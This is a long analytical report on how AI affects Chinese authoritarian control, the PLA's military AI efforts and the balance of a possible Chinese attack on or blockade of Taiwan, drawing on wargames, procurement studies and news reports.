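The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of the argument in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, using data on Chinese censorship. He found that AI was less accurate at identifying posts to censor when there had been more past censorship. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought. Adding data from freer countries improved the AI's accuracy, so a censor can benefit from other countries' free speech.

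One reply is that false data harms some uses of AI more than others. A camera can record who was in a square regardless of what those people say about the government, which may be why facial recognition seems to work for the police. False data is a much bigger problem when AI is used to judge what millions of people want or whether a policy is failing. AI could therefore help a government catch its opponents without helping it govern well.

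Another reply is that rulers can check their subordinates' reports against satellite and sensor data. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their brightness at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. A ruler could use the same method to detect exaggeration without asking local officials, but it would help only if he wanted to know and his analysts dared to tell him.

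### From control at home to power abroad

A government can become more secure at home without becoming more powerful abroad. The best evidence of a link between the two is about industry. Beraja and colleagues found that AI companies whose first contract came from a security agency in a restive area were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than those whose first contract came from another public body there. Exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 companies. The study did not cover military uses, so it does not show that police contracts would help China find ships or guide missiles.

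China might also gain influence over the governments that buy its systems, because buyers could come to depend on Chinese companies for repairs and updates. The export study counted deals and did not measure influence. One test would be whether, after a deal, buyers moved further toward Beijing's position on Taiwan than similar countries that bought elsewhere.

Chinese leaders might worry less about public anger over the casualties and lost trade of a war over Taiwan if they trusted AI to contain it. This is the link most relevant to Taiwan, but it is conjectural, because the evidence from China is about scattered local unrest in peacetime. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite widespread camera surveillance. Police used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them, but the government still dropped most of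 the restrictions within weeks. The idea that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent is even more speculative, and it cannot be tested with data on facial recognition.

False data could make China more dangerous without making it stronger. A leader who heard only good news about his armed forces, some of it from AI trained on falsified reports, might start a war he was likely to lose. Russia's leaders made this kind of mistake without AI in 2022, when they expected a quick victory in Ukraine.

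## What the Chinese military does with AI

Whether AI could mislead China's leaders about their own armed forces depends on what those forces use it for. The PLA publishes a lot about the AI it wants, but very little about which AI tools ordinary units have or how well they work.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanisation, it acquires modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. In the second, informatisation, it connects them so that they can share data. In the third, intelligentisation, it uses AI to analyse the data and to support or automate decisions. China has made significant progress on the first two, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

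A mechanised missile battery on the coast can fire its modern missiles only at ships its own radar detects. A networked battery can also fire at a ship a satellite has found beyond the horizon. In intelligentized warfare, software would pick out a warship among hundreds of merchant vessels, track it and recommend which battery should fire.

The PLA hopes AI will make its decisions faster and its attacks more precise. Its theory of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, and AI would help find the weak points. RAND (2026), which analysed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals, links intelligentization to the goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. That timetable is closer to the decades Ding expects than to the weeks in Anthropic's account.

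### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The most detailed public evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the documents, then read a large share of them. They concentrated on sensing, targeting, command, communications and cyber operations.

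Many of the requests address American strengths. US submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones, so the PLA wanted software that could recognise submarines from sonar data and predict underwater temperatures, which affect how sonar works. It also wanted to detect and jam satellite signals, and to combine satellite images, radar and video to find and track ships.

Other requests concerned command, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for systems that would use news, social media and business data to predict political tensions and unrest. The PLA also wanted a deepfake system that would have a library of material in at least ten languages and let operators swap people's faces in videos and generate scenes with sound. Many requests were more routine, such as those for translation software, weather forecasts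 for ships and security cameras for bases.

These documents show what the PLA wanted, which may be quite different from what it got. Probasco and colleagues could not tell how many projects produced working systems that the PLA adopted. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None was for a major weapons system.

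The total of 9,000 also overstates how much AI the PLA was seeking, because it includes requests for data storage, virtual reality and other technology that might only support AI. But the sample excludes classified projects, which probably include the PLA's most advanced work. The researchers did not count the requests for each use, since many were too vague to classify. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

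The study is more informative about how the PLA buys AI. Short, cheap projects let the PLA drop failures quickly. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier study of contracts the PLA had awarded, found that state-owned companies still led but that newer suppliers appeared to play a substantial role. This counts somewhat against Ding's view that China is poor at sharing technology between civilian and military industry, although neither study measured whether the United States does it better. Many of the PLA's requests excluded companies less than three years old, which would keep out some of the most inventive firms. The PLA made exceptions, since it asked for models from DeepSeek, which started only in 2023.

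### What it has tested and used

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models that covers the PLA's use of DeepSeek, Qwen and others in cyber training. The report recommends banning the models from federal systems, and the seven-month investigation behind it mostly examined American companies that use them, such as Airbnb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anyone can download many of these models, so the PLA could train with them without their developers' help. Using a model in training also doesn't show that it would be effective in a real attack.

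In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon said that hackers linked to the PLA increasingly use AI to map adversaries' networks, according to *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), a summary by FDD, a Washington research institute. This means finding out which computers a network contains and how they connect, which attackers usually do before trying to disable anything. The Pentagon also reported that the PLA was integrating AI into drones and training them alongside human operators, and that it still relied on smuggled American chips. Outsiders can't easily verify these claims, which come from a rival government.

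In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a PLA test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones at once, Military Times reported. The soldier could have given each drone only about 18 seconds of attention an hour, so the software must have done nearly all the flying and coordination. This would be a real achievement if the task was difficult, but a television broadcast is poor evidence of how the drones would cope with jamming, bad weather or enemy fire.

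The navy has also begun to put AI on a ship already in service. In March 2026 an official military website announced that the frigate *Qinzhou* was getting an algorithm to cover blind spots in its air defences. Work on electronic warfare seems less advanced. Chinese engineers argued in an April 2026 paper that China could use AI to build radars and communications systems that are faster and more resilient than any now in use, according to The Star's *‘New form of war’* (2026).

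### The BladeAI simulation

In September 2026 BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province, posted a promotional video of just under three minutes on its website, giving an unusually explicit example of AI planning an attack on Taiwan. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations found the video and showed it to the British newspaper The Telegraph. NDTV Profit's *48 Hours To Capture Taiwan?* summarises The Telegraph's report.

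The simulation has nine phases. The software sets objectives, chooses weapons, and assesses the weather and Taiwan's forces. It then checks the state of Taiwan's early-warning aircraft, radars, air-defence batteries and runways. In the fourth phase, it ranks the most valuable targets: a radar station in the mountains, nine Patriot missile-defence batteries, and the air bases at Chiayi and Hualien. For each target, it generates a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it, and specifies which weapons and jamming to use.

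After 24 simulated hours, the software estimates each side's remaining forces. At the end, it recommends a "balanced" plan, which it predicts would destroy 80% of the Patriot batteries and damage the runways at both bases within 48 hours. The purpose is to establish an air and sea blockade around the central and northern parts of the Taiwan Strait. Headlines about capturing the island in 48 hours therefore overstate the software's prediction.

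The company's link to the PLA is uncertain. Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului* reports that the company advertised that it had sold its target-identification module to a PLA academy, but later removed all references to the sale. Accounts of The Telegraph's report give no evidence of the sale beyond the company's advertising. The company may have removed the claim because it was sensitive or because it was untrue. Nothing in these accounts shows that the PLA commissioned the Taiwan scenario or that any operational command uses the software.

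The simulation also leaves out cyberattacks and any intervention by the United States or Japan. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said it pays too little attention to China's navy and Taiwan's east coast, according to Okaz's *48 ساعة لحسم المعركة.. محاكاة صينية تكشف سيناريو السيطرة على تايوان*. She thought the narrow scope might be deliberate if the software was for training. In a war, the PLA would also have to find the Patriot batteries, which can move, while a promotional video can assume that China knows where they all are.

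Weber said other Chinese companies offer simulations of submarine warfare and battles in the South China Sea, but none had been so explicit about Taiwan, according to Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială chineză simulează un plan în nouă etape pentru cucerirea Taiwanului*. Western armed forces also use simulations, so the video is better evidence of a market for such tools in China than of a decision to attack.

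The public examples range from reported use to research proposals:

| Status | Capability | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in use | Mapping adversaries' networks; language models in cyber training | How much AI improves the results |
| Being added to a ship in service | Air-defence software on a frigate | Whether it works against real missiles |
| Demonstrated in a test | One soldier supervising about 200 drones | Performance under jamming and fire |
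| Advertised by a company | BladeAI's Taiwan simulation | Whether the PLA uses it |
| Requested by the PLA | Submarine recognition, control of 80 aircraft, deepfake library | Whether anyone delivered a working system |
| Proposed by researchers | Faster, more resilient radars and communications | Whether it can be built |

### Experience and centralised command

The PLA wants AI partly to make up for its lack of combat experience. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems, which analyse information and suggest options, as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But combat is also an important source of data for military AI. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Military Times that the PLA lacks the operational data that the US military has gathered over decades of fighting abroad. According to The Decoder, it also lacks many of the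 classified images of military equipment and recordings of radar signals needed to train its models. A model that wasn't trained on a particular radar's signal may fail to recognise it in a war.

Yi also sees a conflict between the PLA's centralised command and the quick local decisions that make AI most useful. A warship moving at 30 knots travels 15 nautical miles in half an hour. If a missile crew has to wait that long for permission to fire, finding the ship a few minutes sooner helps little. AI might instead help senior commanders control more units directly, which would suit the PLA's habits better, but that would require communications that kept working under attack.

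Political control could also limit which systems the PLA adopts. Bresnick told Military Times that the government worries about AI producing information that contradicts Xi or the Party. A planning system that could not report bad news would be of little use to a commander.

### The purges

Xi has meanwhile removed many of the PLA's senior officers. According to China Leadership Monitor, the current wave began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff.

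The MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, cites a database of 101 senior officers who have been dismissed or gone missing. The purges have affected about 52% of the PLA's leadership positions. By August 2026, only two of seven members remained on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. They were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

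PLA units can keep testing drones while the purges leave top posts empty, and the purges are not direct evidence of how good the PLA's AI is. They do more damage to joint operations, which need experienced commanders to coordinate the services. Some of this damage may be temporary. The analyst Joel Wuthnow expects better-qualified officers to take over in the late 2020s, but thinks they will have less standing to challenge Xi if he is too confident about a war.

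### Who decides, and on what information

The PLA's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, insists that AI will not replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the paper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He found 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations.

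Much of the increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI, while its message stayed fairly steady. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share affirming the commander's final say went from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, while those affirming the commander's final say rose 3.4-fold. Lim also counted only how often certain phrases appeared, and the newspaper publishes only what the military leadership allows. His count is good evidence of the PLA's official position but cannot show what officers believe or would do in a war.

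Lim thinks this position conflicts with Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul's idea that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for officers they don't trust. But both could be right, because a commander could keep formal authority and still approve almost everything the software recommended, especially if he had little experience or feared blame for overruling it.

His more important argument is that the PLA's own reports can also be false. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. Planning software that uses their reports will then produce plans for forces that do not exist. Suppose ten brigades have 100 landing vehicles each and report that 90% work when only 70% do. The software will plan for 900 vehicles when there are 700. A more capable model with no other information could not correct this, because all the reports are wrong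 in the same direction.

China's military leadership knows that units falsify results. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued regulations against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The PLA Daily discussed the quality of AI training data in 77 articles in 2025 alone. But Lim found no article that linked the pressure to misreport inside the military to the data its AI would use. He accepts that writers may see the link but be unable to publish it, because they would be criticising Xi's purges.

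Lim limits the argument to systems that depend on what people report, such as those that plan logistics or assess readiness. Software that finds submarines by sonar or ships by satellite is much less exposed to false reports. He gives no example of a Chinese military system that failed because of such reports, so the risk is plausible, but nobody has measured its size. Sensor data could expose some of the exaggeration, as it could with inflated growth figures.

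According to The Decoder, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that rivals might also flood social media with false signals to mislead AI that relies on public information. If China's software wrongly identified those signals as preparations for an attack, Beijing might escalate a crisis that neither side wanted.

### How the US military compares

The United States is ahead of China in using AI in war. Malcolm Davis of ASPI told Military Times that AI had played a key role in identifying targets and planning missions for American and Israeli forces in the Iran war. The US military also uses the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, for targeting. In September 2026, researchers at CSET wrote that such systems were transforming how the US military operates. There is no comparable public evidence of the PLA using AI in combat.

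In March 2026, the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, called the American lead "commanding", noting that the United States had more than 4,000 data centres and China about 400. This is a poor measure of military AI, because data centres vary greatly in size and most serve civilian customers. Yi's evidence is more persuasive. She said Chinese scholars openly accept in their writing that China cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI.

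China may be ahead in some areas. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan thinks it has overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, partly because it already has ships that carry drones. China's cheap, short projects may also let it learn faster than the Pentagon, which has long been slow to buy new technology. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which, according to The Decoder, effectively cut the company off from government work.

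American success in Iran is also weak evidence of how the same systems would perform against China, which has far more missiles, satellites and ships than Iran and is better able to disrupt the networks the systems need. Beijing can also learn from the war. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI. The PLA can copy some of the American methods, but not the data US forces collected while using them.

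## Whether AI would make Taiwan easier to take

To conquer Taiwan, the PLA would have to weaken the island's defences, carry an army across the strait, keep it supplied and then win on land. AI would help with some of these tasks much more than others. It can speed up finding targets and choosing weapons, but it does little to help load ships or unload tanks. Wargames are the best public evidence on which tasks would decide the outcome, although the most detailed ones did not model advanced AI.

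### What the invasion games found

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. Players made the decisions for each side, and fixed rules determined the outcome of the fighting. CSIS based the rules on weapons data and on past operations such as the Normandy landings (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023, *The First Battle of the Next War*). Most games covered about three weeks of combat.

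Three "base" games used the assumptions the researchers thought most likely. China lost decisively in two of them. In the third, its troops captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes stopped them from using it. Another 18 or 19 games (Cancian and colleagues give both numbers) used assumptions that favoured China, such as late American mobilisation or a slow Taiwanese army. None of these ended in a clear Chinese victory, but only three ended in a decisive Chinese defeat. China did win when Taiwan fought alone.

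| Average result | Base games | Pessimistic games |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese troops ashore at the end | 30,000 | 43,000 |
| Share of Taiwan under Chinese control | 7% | 17% |
| US combat aircraft lost | 270 | 484 |
| Japanese combat aircraft lost | 112 | 161 |
| Chinese combat aircraft lost | 155 | 327 |
| US and Japanese ships lost | 43 | 28 |
| Chinese ships lost | 138 | 113 |

The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base game. Taiwan lost all 26 of its major warships and about half its air force. Chinese missiles destroyed about 90% of the lost American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft while they were on the ground.

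Cancian and colleagues conclude that an invasion would probably fail if four conditions are met. Taiwan has to resist, the United States has to join within days and at full strength, Japan has to let American aircraft fight from bases there, and the United States needs enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The first three depend mostly on political decisions, which AI could influence only indirectly.

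Cyberattacks also had only modest effects in the games. An American attack could cut the power to some Chinese ports and reduce China's shipping capacity by 20% for one turn, but it could not black out eastern China. Much more capable AI might let either side's cyberattacks do more damage than the games allowed.

### An invasion, step by step

Taiwan and the United States might get less warning of an attack than they once expected. Stares and Sacks point out in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last* that many of the missiles, air defences and fighters China would need are already within reach of Taiwan. Chinese aircraft and ships also operate around the island so often that an exercise could hide the start of an attack. The Taiwan chapter (*Chapter 11*) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report adds that new assault ships and mobile piers have improved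 China's ability to invade "with little advance warning".

AI could help analysts search satellite images, shipping data and radio traffic for signs that an exercise is cover for a real attack. But attacks are so rare that even good software would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose China holds 100 large exercises for every real attack, and the software flags 95% of attacks and 5% of exercises. Only about one alarm in six would be real. Responding to every alarm would be exhausting and possibly dangerous. Stares and Sacks warn that if the United States moved its forces to protect them, China might think the United States was preparing to intervene, and might strike first.

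AI would help China more against targets that move, such as air-defence batteries and the trucks that carry anti-ship missiles, than against airfields, which China can find for its opening strikes without AI. A truck can hide in a tunnel, drive out, fire and leave, so the PLA has to spot it and get a weapon there before it moves. Software that searches images quickly would shorten the time this takes. Taiwan could respond with decoys and more hiding places, neither of which requires AI. Dispersing aircraft would also limit the benefit of AI, because better targeting would not give China more missiles. Cancian and colleagues calculate that if the United States and Japan spread their planes widely enough over civilian airports, China would have to use one missile on each plane.

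Improvements on the two sides could offset each other. Suppose, for example, that Taiwan has 400 anti-ship missiles, China destroys 30% of them early, and 25% of the rest hit a ship.

| Case | Destroyed early | Hit rate of the rest | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 25% | 70 |
| Chinese targeting improves | 60% | 25% | 40 |
| Taiwan's guidance also improves | 60% | 40% | 64 |
| Taiwan also adds decoys | 45% | 40% | 88 |

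The net effect depends on whether China or Taiwan improves more. If China destroys 60% of Taiwan's missiles, Taiwan needs a hit rate of about 44% to get back to 70 hits. At a hit rate of 40%, it would need 38 more missiles to do so. Without any improvement in guidance, it would need 300 more.

A hit rate of 25% is close to the historical record. Cancian and colleagues cite figures showing that 27% of the anti-ship missiles fired since 1967 at alert ships that were defending themselves hit. In their base games, however, fewer than 6% of subsonic missiles got through ship defences. At that rate, Taiwan would score only about 16 hits at the starting point. The quality of China's ship defences could therefore matter more than anything in the table, and the PLA is already adding AI to the air defences of one frigate.

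AI seems most likely to help the defenders during the crossing, because an invasion fleet cannot hide. In the base games, China had roughly 95 large amphibious ships, including civilian ferries. They had to anchor off the beaches to unload and then go back for more troops.

AI might affect one of the most important assumptions in the games, which is how well JASSM-ER missiles can hit moving ships. The United States has a large stock of these missiles, which are designed mainly to hit targets on land. Nobody outside the military knows whether their infrared seekers can recognise a moving ship. The base games assumed they had a modest ability to do so, and China often lost its amphibious fleet within about ten days. When only this assumption was changed, one game still ended in a decisive Chinese defeat, but two ended in stalemates that leaned against China. AI is good at recognising objects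 in images, so better software might give the United States thousands more anti-ship missiles without it having to build any.

That software would still have to work in a war. Before Vietnam, tests suggested that the American AIM-7 air-to-air missile would hit 71% of the time, but its kill rate in combat was 9%.

Once Chinese troops land, much depends on how fast Taiwan can send its army to the right beach. Slow Taiwanese reactions were among the changes that helped China most in the war games, especially when it landed in the lightly defended south. AI could help Taiwanese staff officers plan routes around destroyed bridges, but it could also help Chinese drones watch the remaining roads.

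The landing force would then need ports and airports to bring in enough troops and supplies. At Gallipoli in 1915, the British could land only 300 to 400 tons of supplies a day, about a fiftieth of what Cancian and colleagues thought China could land at the start of an invasion. If China lost its large ships and had to use small civilian boats, it could land far less. Scheduling software can make better use of the remaining ships and cranes, but it cannot replace those that are lost. The software would also do harm if it relied on false reports of how many boats were ready.

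Cancian and colleagues think conquering the whole island would take many months unless Taiwan surrendered. Small drones would help both armies see around buildings. Facial recognition might later help an occupying force find resistance members, but only in places it already controlled. Overall, AI would probably help China most before its fleet sailed and Taiwan most while the fleet was at sea.

Drones have a larger role in a more recent wargame. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that players compared two possible American air forces in a Chinese invasion. One was close to what current plans would produce. The other had fewer fighters in total but more bombers, radar aircraft and drones that fly alongside crewed planes. The players unanimously preferred the second. According to 19FortyFive, the Mitchell Institute, which ran the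 game and published the results in April 2026, concluded that the US Air Force on its current path could not reliably prevent an invasion by 2035.

This is weak evidence about AI. The two forces differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the drones contributed. The institute is also part of an association that campaigns for the Air Force, and the result supports a request for more aircraft.

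### A blockade

AI that makes ships easier to find could help China in a blockade, because the exposed ships would be the ones bringing supplies to Taiwan. China could threaten merchant ships with missiles, mines and submarines without sending an army across the strait. Its own warships would still be at risk if they enforced the blockade at close range.

CSIS ran 26 blockade games set in 2028, each with up to 20 weekly turns. In most of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's options ranged from boarding ships with its coast guard to attacking American bases in Japan. Taiwan might act alone, or the United States might escort convoys or strike the Chinese mainland. In five others, the players decided how far to escalate, and some of those games became very violent while others ended in compromise.

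CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) found that electricity was Taiwan's main weakness. If no ships got through, Taiwan's coal would run out in the ninth week and power production would fall to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Food would not be a problem even after 26 weeks.

In one wargame, China attacked ships offshore and the United States escorted convoys. Electricity fell to 35% of normal before the convoys restored it. Taiwan and the United States lost more than 100 merchant ships. Both sides also lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and together they suffered thousands of casualties. If China bombed the power grid itself, Taiwan had great difficulty supplying electricity no matter how many ships arrived.

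These games did not model advanced AI either. AI could help China work out which ships leaving Japan were carrying cargo for Taiwan and direct submarines towards them. But Taiwan depends on liquefied natural gas, which arrives in large, specialised tankers that are easy to recognise without AI. For the defenders, AI could help detect mines and submarines, choose safer routes and ration electricity. If rationing reduced coal use by 10%, nine weeks of coal would last ten. Taiwan's energy policy matters more. After eight weeks without imports, Taiwan would still have about 80% of its electricity if it had stockpiled fuel and made other preparations, but 20% if it had replaced coal and nuclear power with renewables and gas.

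Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out* that a blockade would not be an easy or safe option for Beijing, because it could grow into a large war. Kavanagh agreed at the report's launch that a blockade would be difficult for everyone. She added that Taiwan would need different weapons to break a blockade from the ones that analysts have urged it to buy to stop an invasion.

### Quarantine, cyberattacks and influence

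A quarantine would demand less of the PLA. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. China's coast guard might inspect only some ships, or only those that refused to file papers in China.

AI could help China target this kind of selective pressure more precisely. Software could combine ship movements, ownership records and insurance data to identify companies that are likely to comply because they do a lot of business in China. China could then frighten off much of Taiwan's trade by stopping only a few ships. Taiwan and its partners could use similar tools to document the pattern and insure the companies under pressure. But their hardest decision would be whether to use force against China's coast guard, and better software would not help much with that.

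Cyberattacks could support any of these operations or take place without them. In the CSIS invasion games, each side could exploit certain flaws in the other's networks once, for a large effect. An attack usually reveals the flaw it uses, and the victim then fixes it. If AI can find new flaws quickly, an attacker might cause one power cut after another. Defenders can use the same AI, but a power company may need months to update equipment that it can't easily switch off.

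US intelligence agencies do not expect cyberattacks to be decisive. In March 2026 they judged that if the United States intervened, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). Even recoverable disruptions could matter, because China gained a great deal in the CSIS war games when American forces arrived late.

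Influence operations matter most if they weaken Taiwan's will to fight. Cancian and colleagues found that nothing else could save the island if it surrendered early. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms, and he answered it almost at once. A better fake might work for a few hours if China had also cut Taiwan's undersea cables and phone networks. Taiwan can prepare by agreeing how the government will prove that its orders are real, and by telling soldiers and the public to ignore any announcement of surrender.

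### What recent wars show

Ukraine's war at sea offers some encouragement to Taiwan. Ukraine had almost no navy in 2022, but it used missiles and uncrewed boats to sink several Russian warships and drive most of the Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. People steered most of those boats by remote control, so this was more a success for cheap drones than for AI. Russia's ships could retreat to safer ports, but a Chinese invasion fleet would have to come close to Taiwan's shore to land its troops.

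AI has made drones harder to jam in the war in Ukraine, where some can keep following a target that a person has chosen after they lose their radio link. That would be valuable around Taiwan, where both sides would jam heavily. But the small drones that do so much of the killing in Ukraine usually fly less than 20 kilometres, much too short a range to cross the strait. Taiwan could use them at its beaches, while China would have to bring its own across by ship. According to The Washington Times, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, plans to use thousands of low-cost drones in the air and at sea to help deter an attack.

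The PLA had already invested heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarms before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Chinese officers may therefore be inclined to see the war as proof that they were right.

Gaza shows that AI can produce targets much faster than people can check them. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army disputed the account. Israel had watched this small territory closely for years and faced almost no air defences, so its experience is weak evidence of how well China could find camouflaged missile trucks in Taiwan's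 mountains.

Recent wars have also shown how easily a weaker force can deter shipping companies. Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and most large container lines rerouted around Africa even though American warships were there to protect them. China could threaten shipping around Taiwan far more than the Houthis did in the Red Sea, with or without AI.

### Taiwan's own use of AI

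Whether Taiwan's military gains from AI offset China's depends partly on how quickly Taiwan adopts it, and so far Taiwan has been slow. Chao and Bresnick (2026) write in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* that Taiwan's armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI, although Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips.

A review of all publicly available Chinese-language articles published since 2023 by Taiwan's military journals and the defence ministry's think tank found nearly 50 about AI, compared with nearly 90 on drones and other uncrewed systems. Only about a third of the AI articles dealt with the problems Taiwan faces in using AI. The number of articles is a poor measure of what armed forces can do, particularly when they keep their best work secret, but the articles are useful evidence of what Taiwan's own experts worry about. They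 describe six barriers: governance, digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, cooperation with civilian companies, and a shortage of skilled people.

The ministry has no single framework for military AI and no common technical standards, so the army, navy and air force could each build systems that do not work together. In the missile example, a navy radar might find a ship that an army battery could hit, but the battery's software would have to be able to read the radar's data. American forces coming to Taiwan's aid would face the same difficulty.

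Taiwan has started to respond. Since 2024 its defence ministry has set up a defence innovation office and an AI office, which is working on image recognition and cyber defence. The ministry also plans a committee to oversee AI risks and testing. Chao and Bresnick want the AI office to set rules and priorities for the whole military rather than just promote adoption.

Money may be harder to find. In May 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed a special defence budget 38% smaller than the government had proposed, according to *Taiwan Defense and Military Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing. The proposal had included money to develop weapons in Taiwan. Opposition lawmakers wanted that spending in the annual budget, which they can scrutinise more closely, so the money might still come, but later.

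### How likely an attack is

The most authoritative public judgement is still the US intelligence assessment of March 2026, which found no current Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that the agencies also expect China to prefer unification without force, while keeping the option of using it. China's plans could change, and the assessment does not rule out a blockade or quarantine.

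ASPI's *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* (January 2026) called both a blockade and an invasion unlikely in 2026, repeating its author's forecast for 2025. It treated China's new ships and missiles as the strongest argument for an attack, and counted the purges of China's generals and the country's weak economy among the arguments against. Both forecasts had held up as of early December 2026. Two years without an attack are consistent with a low annual risk, but even if the risk were 10% a year, the chance of two such years would be 81%.

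Specialists are more confident that China could put pressure on Taiwan than that it could carry out an invasion. In a CSIS survey of American and Taiwanese experts published in January 2024, about nine in ten of the Americans thought China could carry out a quarantine, but only about a quarter thought it could carry out an invasion. The Taiwanese experts were more sceptical about both. The survey is almost three years old, and the PLA has since gained new landing equipment.

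The USCC is more worried about the near future. In chapter 9 of its November 2026 report, "Taiwan: A Crucial Window for a Critical Partner", it says the next 24 months could shape relations between Taiwan and China for years. According to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the commission reasons that by 2028 Xi will probably have a stronger military but less confidence that political and economic pressure can bring about unification, so he might turn to a quarantine or blockade. The commission's chair, Randall Schriver, said it chose 24 months because the period includes the PLA's 2027 goal, Taiwan's local elections in November 2026 and its presidential election in 2028.

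None of Schriver's reasons involved AI, but AI could still add to the risk he described if it made a quarantine easier to run just as Beijing lost hope of a political solution. The commission's view is consistent with that of the intelligence agencies, because a government with no plan to invade can still become more likely to try something less drastic.

The local elections on 28 November gave Beijing a reason for pessimism. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. The Kuomintang won 11 and kept Taipei and New Taipei (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*). Ha thinks the result makes the Democratic Progressives more likely to win a fourth presidential election in a row in 2028.

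But local elections are an unreliable guide to national ones. Lai's party did badly in the 2022 local elections, and he still won the presidency 14 months later. The Kuomintang could recover in the same way, and Beijing would risk ruining that chance by starting a blockade before the vote. If the commission is right about how Xi thinks, the risk would rise most after a Kuomintang defeat in 2028. Even a Kuomintang victory might only postpone the problem, because most people in Taiwan would still oppose unification.

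## Whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack or invite one

Taiwan's chip factories, as well as Beijing's hopes for a political settlement, could affect a decision to attack. Many people in Taiwan believe the factories protect the island. Others argue that the factories have become a reason to attack it, because American AI depends on them far more than Chinese AI does.

### The silicon shield

In an article for Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center traces the term "silicon shield" to the journalist Craig Addison, who wrote in 2000 that the United States would fight to protect its supply of Taiwanese technology. Addison compared this to 1991, when American forces drove Iraq out of oil-rich Kuwait. A later version of the idea adds the independent claim that China will not attack because it needs the chips too.

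China needs Taiwan's chips. Roy writes that China gets about a third of its chips from Taiwan, and Vision of Humanity reports that it takes over half of Taiwan's chip exports. But US export controls keep the best AI chips out of this trade, so losing the trade would hurt China's phone and car makers more than its AI labs. China's share of all Taiwan's goods exports has also fallen, from 42.3% in 2021 to 23% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

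Roy doubts that economic losses would decide whether China attacks. In the early 1980s, many observers expected China to let Britain keep running Hong Kong because the colony earned China so much money. China took Hong Kong back in 1997, and from 2020 it dismantled the city's civil liberties at some risk to its economy.

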